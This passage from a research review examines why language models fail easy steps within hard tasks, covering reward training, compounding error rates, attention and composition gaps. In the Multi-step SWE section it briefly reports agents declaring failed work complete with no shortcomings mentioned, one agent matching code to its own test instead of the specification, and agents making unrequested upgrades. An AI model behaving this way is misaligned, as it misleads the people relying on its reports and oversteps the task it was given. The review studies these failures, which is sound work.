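Cheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off, but across subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps either on all their maths problems or on the harder ones that remained after filtering:

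| Test | All maths problems | Harder maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard maths) | 15.8% | 21.7% |
| MATH-500 (easier maths) | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| HumanEval (easier programming) | 82.3% | 73.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programming) | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| HiTab (easier questions about tables) | 56.5% | 53.5% |
| MultiHierTT (harder questions about tables) | 32.0% | 35.5% |

Harder training problems improved results even on the easier maths test. The clear losses were on easier tasks in other subjects, and a developer could probably reduce these losses by training on those subjects too. None of the three studies measured whether models became worse at steps such as unit conversion.

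### Right answers with wrong steps

An outcome reward can reinforce a wrong step. If an attempt contains a false calculation but ends with the right answer, and some other attempts in the group fail, every token in that attempt gets a positive advantage, including those in the false calculation.

In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined how this kind of training affects copying and arithmetic. They gave Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters a network of ten variables, with the probabilities linking them, and asked for the probability distribution of one variable. The hard part is working out how to combine the probabilities. The model also has to copy the right values from the question and then add and multiply them, which is much easier.

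Lu and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to look for errors in 80 solutions to each of three types of question, before and after training. Copying errors generally became less common, while arithmetic errors fell only a little. On two of the three types, the reward program often marked solutions by the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models as correct despite arithmetic errors.

Training probably reduced copying errors more than arithmetic errors because the program rounded answers to two decimal places. For example, 0.62 × 0.35 is 0.217. If a model writes 0.219 instead, the answer still rounds to 0.22 and the model gets the full reward. Copying the wrong probability usually changes the answer by more than that, so it is more likely to lower the reward. However, the comparison relies on o4-mini's error labels, which are only roughly reliable. When the first author checked 30 labels of each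 kind, 25 of the copying-error labels and 23 of the arithmetic-error labels were correct.

Rounding might also help explain the faulty arithmetic that Gull and colleagues flagged in Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers. If Anthropic trained the model with similar tolerances, small arithmetic errors would often not have reduced its reward. Whether Anthropic did so isn't public.

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) looked at flawed steps more broadly. It trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. Both versions learned from pairs of better and worse steps, taken from the same collection of attempts. For one version, the ranking of steps depended only on the final answers they led to. For the other, it also depended on another model's verdict on each step.

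On 1,500 questions, 40.3% of the first version's correct answers contained at least one flawed step, compared with 26.8% for the version with step verdicts. That version also answered slightly more questions correctly (474 compared with 447). Search-R1, an existing model trained with reinforcement learning on final answers, had a rate of 33.3%.

These percentages probably overstate how often a false step goes uncorrected. Kim and colleagues told the judge model, QwQ-32B, to label a step as bad unless it clearly helped, so a vague or repeated search counted as a flaw even if it contained nothing false. The same judge had labelled the training data for the model that gave the step verdicts, which favours the version that used those verdicts.

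The mismatch seems to be much rarer in mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' solutions to MATH-500 problems with reference solutions, and found that a right answer almost never came with invalid reasoning. But when models had to judge which of two responses was better, they often reached the right verdict and gave wrong reasons for it. This happened in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model.

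Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A model choosing between two responses can guess right half the time, while a maths problem has so many possible answers that a wrong method rarely leads to the right one. This explanation also fits Lu and colleagues' result, because rounding makes many slightly different calculations give the same answer.

But the finding for MATH-500 doesn't rule out small errors in solutions that reach the correct answer. A judge that looks for invalid reasoning may miss a wrong last digit, which Gull and colleagues' arithmetic check is more likely to catch. The MATH-500 problems are also relatively easy for current models. False steps behind correct answers were more common in the much harder physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues studied.

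Programs that check answers can also miss small formatting requirements. In Cheng and colleagues' training, the maths checker accepted different notations for the same answer, and the checker for some programming problems accepted inconsistent formatting. This is sensible for teaching maths or programming, but a model doesn't learn to follow an exact format if it gets the same reward either way. In EngiWorld, a single misnamed column was enough to make an agent fail.

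### How much of this applies to frontier models

An outcome reward penalises the slips that matter most to a user. If a model leaves out the 60 in the pipe problem, its answer falls outside any reasonable tolerance and it gets no reward, however good its physics was. Outcome rewards therefore explain errors that leave the final answer intact better than they explain slips that make it wrong.

RLVR also reduced errors overall in Lu and colleagues' study. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it generally reduced mistakes in method, copying errors and arithmetic errors more than training the model to imitate its own correct solutions did. The training explanation is therefore mainly an account of why some slips remain, not a claim that training makes models careless.

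Most of these experiments used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for much larger ones. Even within Lu and colleagues' study, size changed what the models learned. After RLVR, the smallest model mostly stopped working through the calculation and wrote down an answer, while the two larger models learned to work through it in smaller stages.

Frontier developers don't publish their full training mixes, so outsiders can't tell how many easy problems the mixes contain, whether developers keep training models on problems they have already mastered, or how often individual steps are rewarded. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't inspect the pretraining data even for the small open model they used, so they had to estimate difficulty from the model's accuracy.

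Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than Claude Fable 5.1 on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, so a developer can remove many such failures between two versions. But the improvement could have come from different training problems, different rewards or longer reasoning, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

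## The step-count explanation: small error rates add up

According to the step-count explanation, a model can fail a hard task on an easy step even if it has no particular trouble with that step. Most hard tasks contain a few hard steps and many easy ones, so a tiny error rate on each easy step can add up to more failures than the hard steps cause.

### Sixty easy steps

Suppose a task has one hard step, which the model gets right 85% of the time, and 60 easy steps, each of which it gets right 99.5% of the time. If the errors are independent and any error spoils the answer, then

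$$P(\text{all easy steps right}) = 0.995^{60} \approx 0.74$$

$$P(\text{task right}) = 0.85 \times 0.74 \approx 0.63$$

The model fails the task 37% of the time. In 22% of all attempts, it gets the hard step right but at least one easy step wrong, and these attempts make up about 60% of the failures. A reader of the failed solutions would mostly see good physics with a trivial error, even though the model is 30 times as likely to fail the hard step as any particular easy one.

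The result depends heavily on both rates:

| Hard step right | Each easy step right | Task right | Failures with the hard step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 99.5% | 63% | 60% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 70% | 83% |
| 85% | 99.9% | 80% | 25% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 89% | 53% |

If a model improves only at the hard step, it fails less often, but a larger share of its remaining failures are silly-looking mistakes on easy steps. This can make the model seem more careless even though it has improved.

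An error rate of 0.5% is probably a little high for strong 2026 models on textbook problems. The five best models in EngTrace failed about 1.3% of the problems, leaving rounding aside. Even if every failure was a slip, each calculation spoiled the answer only 0.13% to 0.43% of the time, assuming three to ten calculations per solution, in line with the counts for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-235B-2507. At those rates, slips would ruin 8% to 23% of sixty-step tasks, compared with 26% in the example. This estimate is rough because solutions also contain easy steps that aren't calculations.

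### Execution without planning

To test whether models fail long sequences of easy steps, researchers have to rule out bad planning and missing knowledge as causes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this by giving each model the plan and the knowledge it needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. The plan was a list of these words, given one word per turn, and the model only had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. If "plant" is 34 and "chair" is −12, the total after those two words is 22. The researchers chose short words and small numbers to keep tokenization errors rare.

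The first test used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have completed 15 turns without an error in 86% of runs. The first turn is slightly easier because the total starts at zero, so there is nothing to add. But the models were also much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them.

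Larger models lasted for more turns, even though most of the smaller ones were already nearly perfect on a single turn. A short derivation shows why small differences matter so much. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the number of steps $H$ it can complete with an overall success rate of $s$ follows from $p^H = s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of 50%, raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% raises $H$ from about 69 steps to about 693. A single-step test would show a gain of less than one percentage point, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

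### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes that $p$ is constant, but in these runs it fell over successive turns. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so carrying forward a wrong total doesn't by itself explain the fall.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's own earlier errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. When the history had no errors, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect, so length alone did them little harm. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, in the large models too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it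 happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and another wrong total is a likely continuation of a series of wrong totals. The experiment doesn't establish that cause.

Self-conditioning matters less for the 60-step example than it might seem. The model has no errors of its own to imitate until it makes the first one, and if a single error ruins the task, later errors don't change the outcome. The effect does more harm in work where someone could still repair the first error.

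Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to give correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they worked out each turn afresh. The second explanation fits the findings that their written reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers and that deleting the history also helped models without reasoning. Asking those models to check their own answers helped only partly.

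Sinha and colleagues then named many words in a single turn and searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. The results for four other reasoning models were:

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
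|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the formula above, so it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. At these rates, GPT-5 would make an error somewhere in 60 steps only 0.6% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11% of the time. But looking up a number and adding it is only one kind of easy step, and this task had no hard steps in between. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

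### Chains of programming work

These models date from 2025. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine much newer models on 69 software engineering tasks. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 requests on the same program, such as building an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 and then upgrading it release by release to 5.5. The agent starts each request from the code it left after the previous one. It solves the task only if it passes every step. Each model had four attempts at every task.

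Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but solved only 18.5% of the tasks. This looks like small failures adding up, and in part it is, but independent failures would have done far more damage. No task has fewer than five steps, so with independent steps and the same pass rate everywhere, Claude Opus 5.5 would have solved at most $0.568^5$, or about 6%, of the tasks:

| Model | Steps passed | Tasks solved | Most it could solve if steps were independent |
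|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 0.7% |

The failures must therefore cluster. Across all nine models, steps passed 70.2% of the time after a passed step and 14.1% of the time after a failed one. An agent that builds on its own faulty code is likely to fail again, and most of the grading programs also retest earlier features, so one unrepaired fault can fail several steps. But the percentages mix strong models with weak ones and easy tasks with hard ones, which would produce a gap even if no error affected a later step. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate these causes by starting each step from correct code.

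Failures also cluster in particular tasks. If Claude Opus 5.5 had an 18.5% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would solve 56% of them at least once in four attempts. It solved 31.9%. Gemini 4 Argon came closer to its expected rate, solving 27.5% compared with an expected 35%. No model ever solved any of 38 of the 69 tasks.

The formula also assumes that models don't correct themselves. The agents usually had time to, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. But in 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work complete and mentioned no shortcomings. One Qwen 3.8 Max agent had the specification of an e-mail command in its files but reversed the order of the command's arguments to match a test it had written itself. Other agents caught their errors. In two runs, the agents made the same unrequested upgrade to a component, which changed how the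 program handled some web requests. A GPT-6 Astra agent left the upgrade in place and failed, while the agent in the other run compared the program with the original, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade.

Catching even some errors makes a large difference over many steps. If the model in the 60-step example caught half of its easy errors, it would solve 73% of the tasks instead of 63%. Some uncaught errors also leave the final answer correct. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, reached correct engineering answers despite flawed arithmetic.

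Multi-step SWE is evidence about how failures combine, but not about easy steps, because each of its steps is an engineering request with a time budget of two to four hours and probably contains many easy steps.

### Reliability and the length of a task

If errors accumulate with the amount of work, a model should be reliable only on much shorter tasks than those it can sometimes complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model has an estimated 50% chance of success, and defines the 80% horizon in the same way. For GPT-5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts.

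If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the ratio between the two horizons would be

$$\frac{H_{0.5}}{H_{0.8}} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8} \approx 3.1$$

GPT-5's ratio is about 5.5, so its success rate falls more gradually with task length than it would if the risk of failure per minute were constant. This happens when some tasks are much riskier per minute than others. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were an independent coin flip, GPT-5 would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64.

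Longer tasks are also not always much harder for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. A 30-minute task presumably contains many more steps than a 2-minute one, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of steps determines the failure rate. However, human time is an imperfect measure of the number of steps, since an expert might spend half an hour on a single difficult step.

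Estimates for newer models are less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR has few tasks that long. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and in November 2026 its researchers wrote that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that multiplied all the human times by the same factor would leave GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 unchanged.

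For easy steps, the most useful figure would be a horizon at 99% or higher, but METR doesn't report one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be only one or two minutes. Reliability may also be lower in real work than on METR's tasks, because those tasks are unusually well specified. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

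### Random and systematic errors

An error rate of 0.5% can mean that the model has a 0.5% chance of failing each easy step every time, or that it always fails one easy step in 200 and never fails the others. In the 60-step example, both give the same 63% success rate on a single attempt at many different tasks, but the results differ when the model tries again. If all the errors are random, it solves a task at least once in four attempts 98% of the time. If it always fails particular easy steps, that falls to 74%, because 26% of the tasks contain a step it always fails.

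Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random by having it answer each question at least 30 times. They split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is systematic error. A model with pure bias might answer B every time when the correct answer is A. Variance is random error, as when a model switches between A, B and C from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues mainly report variance as a share of total error. This share ranges from 0 for a model that is always wrong in the same way to 1 for a model whose errors are all inconsistent.

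Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions and programming. On questions where the models reasoned longer, a larger share of their error was random. Those questions also tended to be harder, so they compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The random share of the error was still larger in the longer answers, although their accuracy was about the same. Agents that took more actions on the same programming task showed a similar pattern.

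A build-up of small random errors would produce this result. But a model may also write more because it is already unsure or has gone wrong, in which case the length isn't the cause. Length also doesn't always hurt, since accuracy improved when Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget. The random share also fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They think the extra reasoning probably gave the models more chances to go back and correct errors.

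Averaging several answers from o4-mini also reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but left bias unchanged. Repeating a calculation can therefore remove a conversion error that occurs once in 200 attempts, but not one that occurs every time.

As Qwen3 models got larger, they made fewer errors overall, but their remaining errors on easy questions became more systematic. On the hardest questions, errors tended to become more random, though this trend was noisy. GPT-6.2 Astra fit the pattern for easy questions on Humanity's First Exam, where it got nearly every question either always right or always wrong. If the same holds for easy steps inside hard tasks, the 60-step calculation may predict the average failure rate of future models well but still be wrong about what happens when someone asks again. However, the largest Qwen3 model in this comparison had only 32 billion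 parameters, and the questions tested general and scientific knowledge, not steps such as unit conversions.

### What sets the error rate

The step-count explanation takes the error rate of an easy step as given. It shows how an error rate of 0.5% can make a quarter of all tasks fail, but not why the rate is that high when GPT-5 could look up and add numbers with about one error in 10,000. Bie and colleagues' test of carry errors didn't explain the error rate either, because they chose each model's rate to match its accuracy.

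Tokenization, a prominent main goal and gaps in training could each contribute to the error rate per step, so the step-count explanation conflicts with them only if it claims that nothing about the hard task makes easy steps harder. That claim can be tested by comparing error rates on the same step alone and inside a hard task. If a model forgets to divide by 60 once in 200 attempts, both when the conversion is the whole question and when it is part of the pipe problem, the number of steps is enough to explain why long tasks fail so often. If the model forgets it once in 10,000 attempts when the conversion stands alone but once in 200 inside the pipe problem, something about the larger problem makes the error 50 times as likely, and the number of steps doesn't explain the difference.

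## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

Four tests can help separate the explanations. A researcher can set the easy step both alone and inside the larger task, regroup the digits or hand the arithmetic to code, state the requirement outright, or repeat the same task many times. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Step alone and embedded | Digits regrouped or code used | Requirement stated outright | Same task repeated |
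|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | Fails equally often with the same numbers | Errors fall | No change | The same numbers keep causing errors |
| Attention | Fails more often embedded | No change, because the code omits the overlooked step too | Errors fall | The same requirement is missed again and again |
| Training | Fails more often embedded if the model rarely practised it there | Code removes wrong sums but not skipped steps | Helps with skipped steps but not with wrong sums | Unfamiliar steps fail repeatedly, rare slips come and go |
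| Step count | Fails equally often | Helps only by making single steps more reliable | Little change | Different steps fail on different attempts |

The training explanation is the hardest to test this way because some version of it fits almost any result. A better test is to change what a model is trained on and measure the effect.

Researchers have already run parts of the last three tests. Regrouping digits helped older models add long numbers, and GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. But code made little difference to capable models on environmental science problems. Stating the constraint helped in the CORE-100 scenarios. When Kelly and colleagues repeated easy questions, models failed some of them every time and others only now and then.

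The first test is the central one because the step-count and attention explanations disagree about it. Let $e$ be the chance that a model gets the easy step wrong:

$$R = \frac{e_{\text{embedded}}}{e_{\text{alone}}}$$

The step-count explanation predicts that $R$ is 1, and the attention explanation predicts that it is higher. But a high $R$ wouldn't establish the attention explanation, since a longer text or an unfamiliar combination of steps could also raise it.

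### Two easy steps in one question

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came close to this test with questions that have only two easy steps. One question lists 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and asks how many items go into a weatherproof cabinet for electrical items. The model has to pick out the electrical items and then add 1, 3 and 1. The researchers also tested each step separately. One sub-question asks which items go into the cabinet, and the other names those items and asks how many there are.

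The detailed results cover 16 open models with 3 to 141 billion parameters. On average, the models solved both steps separately for 80% of the 180 test questions but solved only 51% of the full questions. In about three quarters of the failures, the model had solved both steps separately.

| Model | First step alone | Second step alone | Both right alone | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
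| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 95.6% | 95.0% | 91.7% | 62.2% |
| QVQ 72B | 93.9% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 56.7% |
| People without special training | 84.4% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 82.8% |

Accumulating errors can't explain a 29-point gap over only two steps. The 16 models averaged 88% on the first step and 90% on the second, so if their errors were independent, they would still get about 79% of the full questions right. Tokenization doesn't explain the gap either, because the arithmetic sub-question contains the same numbers as the full question.

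Having two steps also isn't a problem in itself. The same models had a gap of less than 1 point on MultiArith, an older set of problems that require two simple sums in a row. The large gap appeared when one step called for everyday knowledge and the other for arithmetic.

Models may fail the full question because it contains more distracting detail than the first sub-question. To test this, Alazraki and colleagues added the numbers to that sub-question but still asked only which items to choose. Most models did somewhat worse, especially the small ones, but the drop was moderate compared with the drop on the full question. The main remaining difference is that the full question asks for a total, and models often fail to make the selection it requires even though they can make it when asked directly. This favours the attention explanation.

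But the sub-question both presents the step on its own and makes it clear that there is a selection to make. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of embedding a step from the effect of not mentioning it. The pipe problem at least gives the flow in litres per minute.

The gap was about as large in reasoning models as in the others, but the researchers limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, which may have held the reasoning models back. Prompting models to write and answer their own follow-up questions hardly helped either, leaving an average gap of 27 points.

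Alazraki and colleagues favour a version of the training explanation, in which training rarely includes questions that mix the two kinds of step. The models were worse at predicting the wording of the full questions, which suggests that these questions were less familiar. The researchers also traced which neurons (small computing units in the network) contributed to the correct answer in two models. The neurons for the full question overlapped by 39% and 54% with those for the arithmetic sub-question, but by only 3% and 10% with those for the everyday-knowledge one. They conclude that the models use only their arithmetic circuits on the full question.

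That conclusion seems too strong. The full question and the arithmetic sub-question have the same answer, 5 in the example, while the answer to the other sub-question is a list of tools. A method that traces contributions to the answer would therefore probably find more overlap between the first two whether or not the conclusion is true. Attention weights are no more decisive. In Llama 3.1 8B, 70.8% of attention went back to the question for full questions, compared with 71.5% and 72.2% for the two steps alone.

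These models date from 2025 or earlier. In a preliminary test of eight OpenAI and Gemini models, parts of which used only 60 questions, all eight also did worse on the full questions than on either step. The two best scored 92% to 98% on the single steps but 67% and 71% on the full questions.

### University problems one step at a time

*Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses much harder problems with many more steps. It contains 449 homework and exam problems from university courses in science, engineering and mathematics, with the instructors' solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 59.7% of the problems right, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 55.5%.

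They then took the problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed and split each instructor's solution into steps, with a question and a checkable answer for each. The model received the original problem, all the earlier steps with their correct answers, and the question for the next step. It usually got 80% to 90% of these steps right.

Gao and colleagues conclude that single steps aren't the main bottleneck. But 80% to 90% isn't reliable enough for a long solution. The text-only problems that the model failed had about 11 steps on average. If each step succeeded independently at those rates, the model would complete all 11 only

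$$0.8^{11} \approx 9\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.9^{11} \approx 31\%$$

of the time. Accumulating errors could therefore account for most of the failures, without any extra difficulty from combining the steps.

The same average could also come from one or two steps that the model always fails. If it always failed one step out of 11 and always passed the rest, its average would be 91%, and with two such steps it would be 82%. The step-count explanation fits occasional failures spread across the steps, while failing the same step every time is an ordinary failure on a hard step. Gao and colleagues ran each step eight times, so their data could show which pattern is more common, but they report averages across problems.

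In their next experiment, they gave the model one step from the solution and asked for the final answer. Supplying the step's question and answer clearly helped, sometimes nearly as much as listing every step's question up to that point without answers. Supplying only the one question did little. Answers helped most for steps in the middle of a solution, where the model often has to combine several earlier results.

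This result counts against the attention explanation for these problems. If the model had overlooked the step, pointing to it should have been enough, because the model could usually do a step when asked. Instead, it had to be given the answer. Most of these middle steps probably aren't easy, though, so the experiment is better evidence about difficult derivations than about failures on easy steps, such as a forgotten 60.

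### Failing with the intermediate answers supplied

Wang, Ma and colleagues went further in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (September 2026) and supplied all the intermediate answers. GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote a list of milestones for each of 354 competition-style maths problems. Six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, including gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V3.1, attempted each milestone separately eight times. They also attempted each full problem eight times without help, eight times with the milestones, and eight times with the milestones and their answers.

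The researchers counted a problem towards the "composition gap" if the model solved every milestone alone at least once but never solved the full problem, even with the answers. This definition is stricter than the usual one for the compositionality gap. The composition gap covered 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model.

GPT-5.5 reviewed these failures and flagged 22% to 29% per model as grading errors, for example because the grading program couldn't read a correct answer or the reference answer was wrong. Without these, the gap was 24% to 37%. Even the reduced figure isn't an estimate of how often models fail this way in general, because Wang and colleagues had selected problems on which one small Qwen model solved the milestones but failed the full problem.

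They re-examined 18 problems that they had labelled in their audit as real failures to combine the steps. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, solved 16 of them at least once when given all the milestone answers. Five of the 18 had defective reference answers.

On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts at each, but failed the full problem in all eight attempts even when given both milestone answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the full problem in six of eight attempts. A random error that occurred in half of attempts would ruin all eight only 0.4% of the time, so Qwen3-8B seems to have been unable to do one of the steps rather than making random slips.

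That step may be the last one, which Wang and colleagues never tested alone because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. Some milestone lists also left out an intermediate step. A model can therefore pass every milestone and still lack an ability the problem requires, so the composition gap doesn't show that an easy step failed.

Naming the steps helped more with problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, than with the university problems. Of 38 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B solved 2 without help in the retest, 5 with milestones from a different problem and 17 with the right milestones. It solved 15 when also given the answers, so adding them didn't help further. Naming the steps probably helped more here because Qwen3-8B, without its reasoning mode, often lacked a plan, while Gemini 3 Flash had a plan but got a step wrong.

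### Larger models, written reasoning and practice

If models fail composite tasks only because small errors accumulate, any change that makes single steps more reliable should help. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) controlled for single-step reliability by looking only at cases where a model could do each step alone. Their tasks join two simple operations, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, or naming the author of a book and then the author's year of birth.

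The gap, meaning the share of these cases in which the model failed the combined task, shrank with model size, from 72% for Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the version with 405 billion. It didn't improve between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. Reasoning models also had smaller gaps than comparable models without reasoning. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek-R1 and 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and it was 18% for o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o, though the two OpenAI models may also differ in ways other than reasoning.

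The models without reasoning had to write the answer at once, which may be why their gaps are so large. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the internal activity of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to see whether it worked out the intermediate result anyway. When the model had to give the Spanish word for an English word's opposite, the English opposite usually appeared first. But it often gave the right birth year for a film's director with no detectable trace of the director's name. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate result appeared.

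The central test is harder to interpret because a model may carry out the same step differently in a short question and a long derivation. It may write out the conversion from litres per minute in the short question, but go straight from 30 litres per minute to a speed in the derivation. These may be different computations with different error rates.

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that combine 2 to 11 historical dates, for example by asking for events in order. To make sure the model reliably knew the parts, they counted a question only if the model answered consistently about each date in several wordings and got each sub-question right. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 69.8% of the questions with four dates and 81.1% of those with eight.

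Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, in which it writes out its reasoning, cut its failure rate from 56.8% to 28.6% on four-fact questions and from 92.3% to 23.1% on eight-fact ones. The step-count explanation predicts more failures on longer questions, which happened only with reasoning off. However, the samples are small, and few eight-fact questions passed the checks.

Yu and colleagues also changed what a model practised, which tests the training explanation directly. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on questions of different lengths and measured how often each copy failed although it knew the facts:

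| Extra training | 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Questions with 2 and 4 facts | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| Questions with 2, 4 and 6 facts, longer training | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| Questions with 2, 4, 6 and 8 facts, longer training | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

The model's knowledge of single facts hardly changed, so the improvement came from practice in combining them. This practice carried over poorly to longer questions, but adding eight-fact questions to the training halved the failure rate on them (last two rows). The kind of training also mattered. A copy trained to imitate worked solutions to two-fact and four-fact questions failed 76.9% of the four-fact questions, a higher rate than with no extra training.

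These results support the training explanation and agree with the finding that a small model fell behind on mastered problems when it reviewed them less promptly. They also suggest that training and step count combine to cause failures, because a longer task gives a model more chances to fail at steps it hasn't practiced enough to do reliably.

But the model also has to sort or compare the dates, and Yu and colleagues didn't include that step among the sub-questions. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made-up facts in the prompt, it failed 32 of the 36 questions for which it had answered all the sub-questions correctly. They also reviewed 251 failures across models and found that 28% were due to scoring or formatting.

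### Where a wrong sign comes from

The studies above count failures on whole tasks. None of them checks whether the model got the hard part right and then failed an easy step, and AgentCoMa has no hard part. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, November 2026) is closer to the pattern in the pipe problem because it looks at solutions that are sound except for a wrong sign.

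Five open models (Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 24B, Phi-4, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B) did two kinds of problem. One was integration by parts, a method from calculus in which each use of the formula introduces a minus sign. The other was the determinant of a four-by-four matrix, a single number calculated from a square table of numbers. The usual method breaks it down into four terms with alternating signs. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B worked out the size of all four terms correctly but wrote a minus in front of the third where a plus belonged:

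$$\text{correct: } 345 - 160 - 120 + 18 = 83$$

$$\text{Qwen2.5 72B: } 345 - 160 + 120 + 18 = 323$$

The third term was already negative, so the extra minus sign made it positive. The study included a wrong answer only if AI judges found that its first wrong value had the right size but the wrong sign.

A network processes text in a series of layers, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated which sign the model favored after each one. Where the estimate was clear, the preference for the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 72% to 97% of the determinant errors, depending on the model, and in 70% to 100% of the errors in integration by parts. Correct signs mostly showed the same pattern, so a late peak doesn't indicate an error.

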